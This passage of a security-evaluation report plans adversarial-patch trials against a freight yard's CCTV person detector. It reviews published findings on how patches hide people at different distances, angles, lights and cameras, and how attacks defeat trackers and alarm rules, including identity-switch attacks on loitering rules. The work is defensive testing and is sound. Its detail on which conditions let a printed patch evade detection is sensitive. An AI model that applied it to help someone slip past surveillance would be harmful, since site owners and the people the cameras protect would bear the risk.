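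In other tests, the effect weakened within a few metres. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes a test filmed from a car as it drove towards a person with an A4-size patch on the chest, starting 20 metres away. When the person held blank paper, the detector, a small version of YOLOv4, reliably found them with confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed the person continuously only when the car was less than 4 metres away. Zheng and colleagues also saw attacks weaken between 0 and 9 metres, and trials with cardboard figures showed the same trend, though with erratic exceptions.

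*AdvSerial* provides the main counterexample. A person walked along the camera's line of sight, between 5 and 30 metres away. In good light and without the attack, all five detectors stayed stable over their normal working range. Under attack, they did worse as the person moved further away. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly stayed below a confidence of 0.5, YOLOv5 detected the person only occasionally, and Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were more reliable close up than at medium and long range. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 metres of range even without the attack, and the attack made them fail even closer to the camera.

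These results are compatible, because distance weakens both the patch and the detector's evidence for a person. If the pattern blurs away first, the detector finds the person again, but if the person's score drops towards the threshold first, even a weakened pattern may hide them. *AdvSerial* gives a similar explanation for one-stage detectors. Its patterns were also on clothing, which can cover far more of the body than a sheet of A4 paper. Most successful demonstrations took place close to the camera, but an owner cannot assume from this that the far end of the strip is safe.

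### Pasted patches and real ones

Photographing a printed patch in every distance and angle bin takes a long time, so most researchers paste a digital copy of the patch into existing pictures. Hingun and colleagues were the first to test this shortcut on a large scale, using 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out the perspective and lighting that a patch on it would have. To choose their methods, they photographed real signs with and without a printed patch and compared those photographs with edited ones.

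They then ran a simpler test, typical of earlier work, in which a clean picture of a sign appeared at a random place on a background photograph, turned by up to 15 degrees. The attacker had full access to the detectors. With a patch about 25 cm square, the simple test gave higher success rates on all three detectors:

| Detector | Simple test | Realistic perspective and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% |
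| YOLOF | 89% | 39% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% |

The gap shrank to between 13 and 18 percentage points for the largest patches. A tester could not correct the simple test's figures by subtracting a fixed amount, because the signs most vulnerable to the patch in that test were not consistently the most vulnerable under realistic conditions. Lighting had a larger effect than perspective. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

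The study's realistic pictures were still edited photographs, and they showed road signs, which are flat and rigid. The results are good evidence that simple pasting can mislead, but the yard's owner can't use them to estimate how large the error would be for a person with a board.

Schack and colleagues at Graz University of Technology compared digital tests with tests in a real room. They set up an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a picture of a person and other objects. They printed a patch meant to disrupt detection of everything in view, shone coloured light on the scene, and then tried to reproduce each change digitally.

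Under one coloured light, YOLOv3 scored a mean average precision of 0.40 in the real room but 0.14, about 64% lower, in the group's closest digital imitation, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's effect. The real patch failed across a range of blue to purple light, while the digital tests showed only slight disturbances to its effect, and at different colours.

The researchers also fixed the camera's exposure and made the room brighter. Once parts of the image became pure white, the printed patch lost its effect, but the digital copy kept working at every brightness level. Making the room darker changed little. In the yard, headlights or a nearby floodlight could wash out a printed patch in the same way, and a daytime picture with a patch pasted in digitally would not show this effect.

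Results in the room and on screen were more similar when the group turned the patch, though the digital patch was stronger. They also put a smaller patch, computed for YOLOv5, directly on the picture of a person. The detector's confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.19 when the patch faced the camera, but was about 0.6 when they turned it 60 degrees either way around one axis. At 30 degrees it was 0.46 in one direction and 0.38 in the other. With a threshold of 0.40, those averages would put the 0.38 position inside the patch's envelope and the 0.46 position outside it.

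All of these tests took place in one room, with ordinary webcams and patches on plain paper. The differences may be larger or smaller outdoors, but colour and glare are clearly hard to imitate by editing a picture.

### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Each photograph of a real patch shows it from only one position. Testers can imitate any position by pasting a picture of the patch into an image, but the patch may then look wrong. *AdvScene* tries to show the patch realistically from any position by building a three-dimensional model of a real place and attaching the patch to a surface in it.

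The researchers first photograph the scene without a patch from many positions. Software then uses a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting to turn the photographs into a model made of many soft-edged, coloured blobs. With this model, the software can draw the scene from viewpoints where nobody took a photograph.

Next, the researchers choose one view, which they call the anchor view, and compute a patch for it with an existing attack method. They do not change the patch after this.

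The third step is the hardest. Only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like, and many incorrect models could match it. The patch might float in front of the object and look right only from that viewpoint. To prevent this, the software recolours existing blobs on the object's surface without moving them and adds small new blobs for the finer pattern. It keeps these close to the surface and uses other views of the scene to check that nothing outside the patch has changed.

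Finally, the software draws the scene from many viewpoints, with and without the patch, and runs the model under attack on every picture. In the main experiments it drew 2,457 views of each scene, varying all nine numbers that describe the viewing conditions.

### Checking the rebuilt scenes against photographs

To test the method, the researchers printed the patches, attached them to seven real objects (three road signs, a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope) and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the rebuilt scene from the same position. For comparison, they reshaped a flat copy of the patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a picture of the clean scene.

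The table shows how often the patches made a classifier give the label the attacker chose. An angle of 0 degrees is a view from straight ahead.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | Rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
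| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All pictures | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

*AdvScene* measures agreement as 100% minus the difference between the success rates of the real patch and a pasted copy. Over all the pictures, the difference was 6.46 percentage points, so agreement was 93.54%. The gap was much larger under 1 metre and beyond 45 degrees, where the real patch almost never worked but the pasted one succeeded in 59.85% of pictures. The pasted pattern was still clear to the classifier where the real patch was too slanted to have any effect.

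The overall figure does not show this because the errors largely cancel out. The pasted patch was too successful in close views from the side and not successful enough in views from straight ahead or from beyond 3 metres.

The rebuilt scenes' overall agreement of 99.30% has the same problem, because it combines small underestimates close up with large overestimates further away. The rebuilt scenes were still more accurate than the pasted patch. Their average error across the eight bins, ignoring its direction, was about 6 points, compared with 19 for pasting. Simply averaging the results hides this difference, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. With each bin counted equally, those averages are 39.3% for the photographs, 42.1% for the pasted patch and 43.2% for the rebuilt scenes, which makes pasting look slightly better. A supplier who offers a simulated test should therefore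 report the size of its error in each bin.

The real patches did best in the table's row for 1 to 3 metres and more than 45 degrees, although such slanted views should weaken them. A few easy objects might explain this, but the results do not include the number of photographs in each bin or the objects they showed. This anomaly is a reason not to treat the other rows as a general rule about angles.

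### What the error beyond 3 metres means for CCTV

The rebuilt scenes were least accurate beyond 3 metres, the range that matters most to a CCTV owner. There they overestimated the patch's success by 15 to 17 percentage points, probably because the object covered fewer pixels, so small faults in the model or in the estimated camera position had more effect. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on near and medium distances.

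Every crossing in the freight yard is at least 5 metres from the camera. Nobody has shown that the method is accurate at that range, and its error might keep growing with distance. Pasting erred the other way, understating the patch's success by 11 to 12 points in the two distance bins beyond 3 metres. The real figure lay between the two estimates in both bins, but two bins are too few to show that this holds generally.

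The comparison with photographs also used only one model, a vision transformer that labels whole pictures. Signs and desk objects keep their shape, whereas a walking person bends, swings their arms and creases their jacket. The experiments also did not cover changes in lighting, weather or motion blur. For the yard, *AdvScene* is more useful for designing a test than for predicting success rates.

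Its larger experiments did include hiding attacks on two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, but only in rebuilt scenes. Of these, 59 showed everyday objects and 28 showed streets with traffic signs, recorded from Waymo's vehicles. The attacks generally succeeded most often near the anchor view and less often as the camera moved away. Across the same views, the range of distances and angles at which they worked differed between the two detectors. Larger patches worked better but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

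In the street scenes, moving the camera one way reduced the patch's effect more than moving it the other way, because the vehicles had passed the signs on one side. A camera in the corner of a yard also films most people from one side, so testers should have the person turn both left and right.

A patch's success can also depend on the place. When the researchers computed a patch for an object in one scene and moved it to the same kind of object in another, its success in producing the chosen label fell almost to the level without a patch. Patches that hide people are usually computed from many photographs, so they should depend less on any one background. Still, a patch that fails in a laboratory's car park may work in the yard, or the reverse.

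### A grid for the freight yard

The evaluator can start with distances of 5, 10, 20 and 40 metres, at which the patch is about 44, 22, 11 and 5.5 pixels wide in the detector's image. At each distance, the person faces the camera, then turns 30 and 60 degrees to the left and to the right. Testing these 20 positions with no patch and with each of the four shortlisted items takes 100 sets of pictures per camera under one lighting condition.

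The evaluator can use edited or simulated pictures to decide which positions need the most testing time, as long as they check those pictures against photographs of a printed patch in the yard. The check should include a position close to the mast with the person turned away, one at the far end, and one under the floodlights at night. If the methods disagree at a position, the evaluator should use the result from the photographs. The evaluator should keep the far positions even if a pasted patch had no effect there, since pasting understated the real patch's success at the longest distances in *AdvScene*'s comparison.

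## Running trials with real cameras

Photographs of someone standing at marked positions show where in the freight yard a patch can work. An intruder keeps moving, so the yard's owner also needs to know what happens when people carry the patch across the strip on a board while the usual night-time cameras and software are running. The unit of this trial is the walk-through, one person's complete pass through the monitored zone.

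The evaluator should settle the size of the trial before it starts. *Gathering Performance Data*, a set of slides from the US laboratory Sandia on testing alarm sensors, tells testers to choose a performance standard and a confidence level first. They should also plan points at which to stop if the system clearly cannot reach the standard. Without such a plan, testers may be tempted to stop after a run of good results. The slides define the probability of detection as holding only "under a well defined set of conditions", so the evaluator has to control and record those conditions.

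### Keep the camera settings fixed

Wei and colleagues measured how much the camera alone can change a result. They photographed the same scene with six cameras. One person carried a patch, and another stood nearby without one as a control. The detector, a version of YOLOv5, found the person without a patch about equally well in every camera's pictures. Its results for the person with the patch varied much more:

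| Camera | Success of the 2019 Leuven patch | Success of Wei and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | 20% | 95% |
| Canon | 35% | 95% |
| iPhone | 0% | 100% |
| Redmi | 10% | 90% |
| Huawei | 20% | 100% |
| Samsung | 20% | 95% |

If the group had tested only with the iPhone, it would have judged the Leuven patch harmless. Each percentage comes from 20 photographs, so the gap between 20% and 35% is three photographs and could be chance, but the gap between 0% and 35% is probably real. The camera mattered much less for the stronger patch, which Wei and colleagues had computed to survive different types of camera processing. The choice of camera therefore matters most when a patch is moderately strong, as an outsider's patch is likely to be.

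Settings inside one camera can have a similar effect. In digital tests, Wei and colleagues simulated four combinations of colour, tone and noise-reduction settings, and the Leuven patch's success rate ranged from 23% to 38%. Their study used phones and stills cameras, so the figures do not carry over to CCTV, but CCTV cameras process their images too. The evaluator should save each camera's full configuration, including its firmware version, exposure, white balance, noise reduction, sharpening and compression, and nobody should change it until the trial ends.

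Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure because a camera on automatic trades brightness against noise as the light changes, which makes the cause of a result hard to trace. But if the yard's cameras normally adjust their own exposure, fixing it would test a system that the owner does not use. The main trial should keep the everyday settings, automatic or not, and include a light-meter reading for every walk-through. A few extra runs at fixed exposure can help explain an odd result.

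Wu and colleagues also blamed the camera for most of the effectiveness their patches lost after printing. They put small paper patches on printed photographs of people and photographed these "paper dolls". The patches worked only slightly better than they had on full-size posters, and worse than in digital tests. The small prints were sharp, so the group attributed the loss mainly to pixelation, camera processing and compression. Paper dolls are also a cheap way to test a print before paying people to take part in a night trial.

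### Clean walk-throughs and controls

The first walk-throughs should be clean, meaning nobody carries anything, to give the baseline miss rate for each route. The evaluator should also mix clean walk-throughs in with the others all night, because the baseline can shift when fog comes in or a floodlight fails.

A plain board of the same size measures the effect of covering the body. The evidence for including one comes partly from road signs. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, fixed printed squares to a stop sign in front of a small test vehicle. For each arrangement they ran the detector for 15 seconds and averaged its confidence that it saw a stop sign. These are the results for the largest squares:

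| Distance | Confidence with no square | Change with white square | Change with black square | Change with three adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |

At 30 cm, a plain white square had at least three-quarters of the effect of any of the three adversarial patches. At 60 cm, a plain black square had a larger effect than any of them. Covering part of a stop sign hides its lettering, so a plain square probably has a larger effect there than it would on a person. The white and black squares gave different results, so the colour of the control matters. A grey that matches the patch's average brightness is a reasonable choice for the yard trials.

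The second control is the ordinary busy picture from the test matrix, printed at the same size and on the same material as the patch. If the patch causes many more misses than the picture does, its particular pattern is responsible.

In their poster trial, Wu and colleagues used three controls, which were a white poster, the Seurat painting and one of their own adversarial posters held upside down. They took 630 photographs in 15 places, at two distances and with the posters at two heights. The upside-down poster did poorly, although it had the same ink, colours and level of detail as the upright one. This control needs no extra printing, but it works only if the patch was not designed to work upside down.

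Garments need their own controls because results from a board are a poor guide to how a jacket will perform. Sweatshirts printed with Wu and colleagues' patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. Posters worked well against another detector, FCOS, but clothes did not. The evaluator should compare the yard's patterned garment with the plain jacket from the test matrix.

Failures need checking too. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes an outdoor trial in which the researchers fixed a printed patch to a Jeep and filmed it from above. The patch had worked digitally, but the printed version failed completely, as did every other print they tried, in various sizes and on various papers. They suspected differences in scale and lighting but could not rule out a mistake of their own. To avoid the same doubt,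 the evaluator should repeat the earlier check on the patch's target model, this time with a close-range photograph of someone holding the finished print.

### Order, routes and the log

The team should run the trials in rounds, testing every item once per round in random order, so that rain or a tired walker affects all the items about equally. If it did all the clean walk-throughs at dusk and all the patch walk-throughs at midnight, it could not separate the effect of the patch from that of the dark.

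People should cross in both directions at the four distances of the photographic grid, and some should also walk straight towards the camera. The walkers should differ in height and build, and a few should move slowly or crouch. The evaluator has to decide whether people hold the board facing the camera, which is the worst case, or facing the way they are walking. Most walk-throughs should be under the floodlights, since the alarm matters at night. Smaller sets should be done in headlight glare and rain.

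*DisPatch* (2025), a study of a defence, shows how the choice of confidence threshold can change the number of attacks counted as successful. Its researchers filmed a person with a 30 cm printed patch indoors, in outdoor light and in outdoor shadow, and two of them checked every result. They counted the patch as successful unless the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. A person detected with a confidence of 0.85 therefore counted as hidden, though many live systems would detect that person. The yard's trial should use the same threshold as the yard's live system.

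The log should record the time of every frame, all boxes with their classes and scores, the tracker's number for the person, and whether an alarm was active. It should include boxes below the threshold if the supplier can provide them. A person who scores 0.42 all the way across a site with a threshold of 0.40 has nearly escaped detection, but a record of alarms alone would not show this. The scores also let the evaluator work out what the detector would have found at another threshold without repeating the walk. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend that surveillance tests report whether failures persist over time, which requires results for successive frames.

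### Cardboard figures and a screen

People never walk the same way twice, which makes it hard to compare two patches fairly. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley and colleagues avoided this problem by placing life-sized cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They showed each patch on a digital screen, so they could change the patch without moving anything else.

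The group filmed the six celebrity cut-outs from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side, and up to 20 degrees above and below. For each patch, they averaged the detector's highest score from each frame. A black screen and a square of random noise served as controls.

Scores fell with distance even for the controls. The adversarial patches also tended to weaken, but for some cut-outs their effect jumped sharply from one distance to the next. Bagley and colleagues attributed this to factors such as imaging losses and ambient light. They expected patches to work best from straight ahead, but this was only roughly true. If results are this erratic when pose, position and lighting barely change, a difference between two neighbouring distances in the yard means little unless it comes from many walk-throughs.

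The group's own patches usually beat the Leuven patch against YOLOv2, the detector they were computed on. The group also tested its patches physically against other detectors, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". This is useful evidence for the yard, whose main case is an attacker with a patch computed on a different model. But if researchers leave out weak results, published physical trials will make patches look more dangerous than they are.

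The screen and cut-outs are well suited to ranking patches before printing a few, but they cannot give a miss rate. An average score of 0.5 could mean that the detector scored about 0.5 in every frame, or that it scored close to 1 in half of them and found nothing in the rest. A screen also produces its own light, so the test leaves out ink, paper and most of the effect of floodlights. The cut-outs don't reproduce swinging arms or a tilting board, and software that reports only moving people might ignore them. When Bagley and colleagues switched to real people, both their patch and the Leuven patch failed in most of the positions they tried.

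### From an office corridor to the yard

The April 2026 pedestrian trials in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* used volunteers and a 24 cm printed patch. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials at each of nine positions, the nearest half a metre from the camera. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. The scenes included offices and corridors. The paper reports no trials with a plain board.

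The yard's patch is larger, at 40 cm, which makes up for some of the difference in distance. Through the same lens, it would look as big at 2.5 metres as the 24 cm patch does at 1.5 metres. But the nearest crossing in the yard is 5 metres away and the farthest is 40. The corridor figures therefore apply to a doorway camera and give almost no information about the strip. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* that patterns from earlier methods commonly have limited success at medium to long distances, and they set out to design patterns without that weakness.

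### What a simulator can replace

Computer simulation avoids the cost and cold nights of outdoor trials. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) put 23 published attacks into CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them against 48 detectors. For most attacks they generated 7,200 pictures, covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 combinations of viewing angle. Every attack appeared alongside clean and random-noise versions under exactly the same conditions, which no outdoor trial could achieve.

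Most of the thirteen attacks on people had a success rate below 20%. Several attacks on vehicles did much better, and one exceeded 70%. Lian and colleagues think the gap exists because designers of vehicle patterns usually allow for a three-dimensional object, whereas most attacks on people use flat patches that work only under particular conditions. Attacks generally did worse than in the papers that introduced them. The group suggests this may be because the benchmark's detectors are newer and more robust, or because its conditions are harder.

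These low rates are reassuring about an outsider using old patches. They do not cover an insider, because Lian and colleagues reused existing patterns instead of computing a new one for each detector. The simulator also cannot reproduce how the yard's printer, lens and image processor change a pattern. Lian and colleagues describe the loss between the digital and physical worlds as often unpredictable.

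For the yard, the evaluator could use a simulator to compare candidate patches in fog, which may not occur during the trial. But the evaluator has to measure the missed-alarm rate with people walking past the yard's own cameras.

### How many walk-throughs

Suppose that 20 people cross the yard with a patch and the system raises an alarm every time. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the system misses a share *p* of crossings, and the crossings are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* of them is

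$$(1-p)^n$$

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 crossings, *p* is about 14%. A system that misses one intruder in seven would detect all 20 nearly 5% of the time. The table gives the number of crossings needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a chosen limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | Crossings needed with no misses | Crossings needed with one miss |
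|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If each crossing takes two minutes, including the walk back and the change of board, 299 crossings take about ten hours for a single patch. The 59 crossings needed for a 5% limit take about two hours.

Small trials can also fail a good system. A system that misses 1% of crossings has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. If the plan allows one miss in 93 crossings, the chance of failing that system drops to 24%. NIST has published tables that help testers balance the number of tests against this risk. The tables cover false alarms from radiation detectors, but the same arithmetic applies to any pass-or-fail test.

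The limit applies only to the mix of routes people walked. If the evaluator divides 59 crossings among four distances, each gets about 15, and 15 crossings without a miss show only that the miss rate at that distance is below about 18%. An intruder who knows the yard will choose the weakest route, so the evaluator should run extra crossings at whichever distance looked worst in the photographs.

Comparing a patch with a control also takes many crossings. Suppose the system misses 7 of 20 people with the patch and 2 of 20 with the plain board, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the pattern made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 13% of the time.

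### Why frames are not separate trials

A ten-second crossing gives the yard's detector 50 frames, so 20 crossings give 1,000. These frames are not independent trials, because consecutive frames are a fifth of a second apart and show the same person, with the same board, in the same light and almost the same place. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. Even if it finds the person in all 1,000 frames, it would be a serious mistake to put 1,000 into the formula and report a miss rate below 0.3%.

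Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a set is worth with

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of crossings, *m* is the number of frames in each, and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same crossing. If ρ were 0, the 1,000 frames would be worth 1,000 observations. At 0.5 they are worth 39, and at 1 they are worth 20, the number of crossings. The formula is for the average result per frame. For alarms, which depend on what happens over a whole crossing, the evaluator should simply count crossings.

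An older British benchmark for video analytics also counted events. The Home Office's *i-LIDS user guide* defines alarm events for each test scenario, and one scenario is a sterile zone like the yard's strip. The Home Office has since withdrawn the guide, and it had stopped distributing the test videos by the end of November 2014.

Walk-throughs are not perfectly independent either. Sixty crossings by one person, with one print, on one dry night, mostly repeat the same test. The evaluator should use at least four walkers, two prints of each patch and three nights, and compare results across walkers, prints and nights. If one walker's dark coat causes nearly all the misses, more crossings by that walker will add little.

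### The people in the yard

A large board blocks the walker's view of the ground, and a freight yard at night has kerbs, cables and perhaps moving trucks. The site should stop all vehicles during the trial, clear the routes beforehand and post someone without a board who can call a halt. The remote control room, the guards and the local police need to know the trial times. A real intruder could take advantage of a night when everyone expects alarms, so a guard should stay on site and treat any alarm outside the planned walk-throughs as real.

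Walkers should agree in writing after hearing what the cameras will record, who will watch it and when the owner will delete it. Bagley and colleagues obtained informed consent for their tests with real people. An employee may find it hard to refuse a manager's request, so paid volunteers from outside are a better choice. The cameras may also film drivers or passers-by beyond the fence who have not consented. The evaluator can mask those areas in the stored copies, much as *DisPatch* removed personally identifiable information from its videos. Data-protection rules differ between countries, so the owner should get legal advice before filming.

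The trial also produces things that would help a burglar. The log records which routes and patches defeat the system, and the white-box board may be the best tool for entering this yard undetected. The evaluator should number every print, collect them at the end of each night, and destroy them and the pattern files once the owner no longer needs them for retesting.

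## From missed frames to missed alarms

Suppose the detector found the person in 15 of the 50 frames logged during one walk-through. A research paper would report this as a 70% attack success rate. The yard's owner wants to know whether the system raised an alarm, which also depends on how the detections were spaced. Fifteen in a row would trigger almost any alarm rule, but they might not trigger any if they were scattered.

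### How a tracker bridges a gap

Most trackers use tracking by detection, which means they build each track (a record of one person's movement) from the detector's boxes. The tracker uses the person's recent position and speed to predict where the next box should be, then matches each prediction to the new box that overlaps it best. Some trackers also compare people's appearance.

According to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a new track is provisional at first. It becomes active if detection boxes keep matching it, counts as lost when they stop, and is deleted if it stays lost for too long. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two settings that control this. The hit count is the number of frames in which the detector must consistently find an object before the tracker accepts it. The reserved age is the number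 of frames without a match after which the tracker deletes the track.

The cited recommendations are 0.2 seconds for the hit count and 2 seconds for the reserved age. These equal 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second, but only 1 and 10 frames at the freight yard's five frames per second. If an installer copied the 60 frames unchanged, the tracker would keep a lost person's track for 12 seconds, longer than a whole crossing takes.

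Some trackers also use weak detections. *ByteTrack* (2021) introduced a widely used tracker that matches low-scoring boxes to existing tracks instead of discarding them. A person already detected with a confidence of 0.8 may therefore still be tracked through several frames at 0.2.

All this makes a person hard to hide once the tracker is following them. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attack that only removes boxes must succeed in 60 frames in a row, which they expressed as a success rate of over 98%. No attack they knew of came close to that rate. But their tests used recorded driving video in which the tracker was already following the car. An intruder who enters the yard with the board raised has no track yet, so they only need to keep the tracker from starting one.

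The 98% figure also depends on how the missed frames are distributed over time. If frames were independent, a patch that worked in 98.3% of them would work in 60 consecutive frames only about 36% of the time. A much lower average could be enough if the misses come in long runs.

### Two alarm rules for the freight yard

Suppose that a patch leaves the detector a 30% chance of finding the person in each of the 50 frames of a crossing, and that the frames are independent. The first alarm rule needs five detections in a row. Let *N*ₖ be the chance that no alarm has occurred by frame *k*, and let *p* be 0.3. Then

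$$N_k = N_{k-1} - (1-p)\,p^5\,N_{k-6}$$

The subtracted term is the chance that the first run of five detections ends exactly at frame *k*, which requires no alarm up to frame *k* − 6, then one miss, then five detections. *N* is 1 for the first four frames and 1 − *p*⁵ at the fifth. At frame 50, *N* is 0.923, so the system raises an alarm in about 8% of crossings.

The second rule needs any five detections during the crossing:

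$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1-\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{50}{i}\,0.3^{i}\,0.7^{50-i}$$

This comes to 99.98%. The detector finds the person in 15 frames on average, so it would very rarely find them in fewer than five. With the same patch and detector, the system misses 92% of intruders under one rule and about one in 6,000 under the other.

### When misses come in runs

Successive frames of a crossing are not independent, as the walk-through calculations showed. The next table uses a simple model of this dependence, in which the detector either finds or misses the person for a whole stretch of several frames. Each stretch has an independent 30% chance of detection, so the average detection rate is 30% in every row.

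| Length of each stretch | Alarm with five in a row | Alarm with any five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (independent) | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 frames | 38% | 99% |
| 5 frames (1 second) | 97% | 97% |
| 10 frames (2 seconds) | 83% | 83% |
| 25 frames (5 seconds) | 51% | 51% |
| 50 frames (whole crossing) | 30% | 30% |

With one-second stretches, a single detected stretch satisfies either rule, so the intruder escapes only if all ten are missed. The chance of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the whole crossing is one stretch, the chance of detection is only 30%. As correlation increases, it therefore helps the strict rule at first and then harms both.

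In real footage, these stretches vary in length. Sensor noise might change the result from one frame to the next, while a dark coat or a board held steady could affect the entire crossing. A per-frame rate of 30% is compatible with every figure in the table.

*AdvSerial* measured how long the misses last. In simulated video of a road junction, with the camera 4.5 metres up, its clothing pattern typically made YOLOv2 miss the person for about 11 frames in a row, and for about 29 at most. The researchers also used a Hikvision surveillance camera to film people in five indoor and five outdoor videos. They ran these through the same small version of YOLOv5 that they had used to compute the pattern. It detected people in ordinary clothes in every frame, but people in the patterned clothes in only 36% of frames when they walked, 16% when they ran and 8% when they crept.

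The figure for walking is close to the freight yard's 30%, though the clothing covered much more of the body than a 40 cm board does. The figure for creeping looks worse for the owner, but someone who creeps stays in view longer. If frames were independent and each had a 7.5% chance of detection, the any-five rule would raise an alarm in 32% of ten-second crossings. For 20-second crossings, this would rise to 88%, provided the rule kept counting throughout.

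### What a looser rule costs

The any-five rule can cause false alarms when the yard is empty. Suppose the detector draws a false box around a bush or a shadow in 2% of frames, at random, and one camera analyses 180,000 frames in a ten-hour night. The table also includes a compromise rule that requires five detections within two seconds. Both time limits are counted in back-to-back blocks.

| Rule | Alarm on an intruder with the patch | False alarms from one camera |
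|---|---|---|
| Five in a row | 8% | One in about five years |
| Any five in two seconds | 56% | One in about 75 nights |
| Any five in ten seconds | over 99.9% | About 12 a night |

With the loosest rule, a single camera would produce about twice the yard's limit of six false alarms a day. The compromise looks much better, but these figures again assume that frames are independent. A shadow that resembles a person for two seconds produces ten false boxes in a row and triggers all three rules. The owner should test each candidate rule on recordings of several ordinary nights, including windy and wet ones, as well as on the walk-throughs.

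If the supplier can replay the logged boxes through its tracker, the evaluator can compare many rules without staging more crossings. The evaluator should then test the chosen rule on new crossings, because a rule tuned to one set of recordings will perform better on them than on others.

### Trackers under attack

*AdvSerial* also ran four trackers on simulated video of people in ordinary clothes and in its pattern.

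| Tracker | Tracking failures, ordinary clothes | Tracking failures, pattern | Longest loss, ordinary clothes | Longest loss, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 8% | 57% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8% | 89% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 15% | 29% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 5% | 6% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

ByteTrack's use of low-scoring boxes did not protect it because, according to the paper, the pattern pushed scores below even the lower limit. QDTrack, which learns to recognise the same person across frames, was less affected. SiamRPN++ was almost unaffected because it follows an image of its target without running a detector. But the target has to be picked out first, so SiamRPN++ could not replace the detector that first detects an intruder.

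An earlier clothing pattern, AdvReal, broke DeepSORT's tracks into more pieces, 22 on average against 5, but its longest loss was only 39 frames. An attack that causes short, repeated losses like these is more likely to defeat an alarm rule that needs unbroken detection than one that adds up detections from scattered frames.

Longer memory gives only partial protection. *See No Evil* (2025) attacked systems that track whoever matches a written description. One of them keeps eight frames in memory, which helped it withstand brief interference but gave no protection against a persistent attack. Wearing a pattern for a whole crossing is closer to a persistent attack.

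### Attacks that change a person's identity

A patch can also interfere with how a tracking system matches boxes to tracks. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) lists three parts of the system that an attacker can target: the detector, the matching step and the rules that create and delete tracks. If a false box overlaps a person's predicted position better than the person's own box, it can take over their track. The tracker then gives the real person a new number, or someone else's.

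In digital tests on 20 driving clips, Jia and colleagues usually needed to manipulate only two or three frames to move a car's track off course. Erasing the car's box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) extended digital attacks to pedestrian trackers.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported the first physical test in *PapMOT*. They computed patches on one tracker, FairMOT, and put them on foam boards 50 cm square. They then filmed three situations and tested the patches on another tracker, ByteTrack.

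- One person carried a board. The detector drew an extra false box, and the person's number changed within 30 frames.
- A person with a board passed in front of someone without one. The tracker gave the carrier two numbers, and an identity switch followed.
- A board stood still, and the tracker took it for a person. When a pedestrian walked behind it, the pedestrian's number changed from 2 to 1.

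White boards, black boards and boards with an ordinary picture left the numbers unchanged, which is good evidence that the computed pattern mattered. But the group judged the filmed results by eye and did not count how often the attack worked. The patches worked from 0.8 to 4.1 metres from the camera, generally within about 15 degrees of straight ahead. The freight yard's nearest crossing is 5 metres away, which is outside that range.

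This kind of attack would also be a poor choice for an intruder there, because it adds a box, and any person in the strip should trigger the alarm. It is a greater threat to a loitering rule. If the rule needs one identity to stay for 60 seconds and the identity number changes every 30 seconds, the alarm never triggers.

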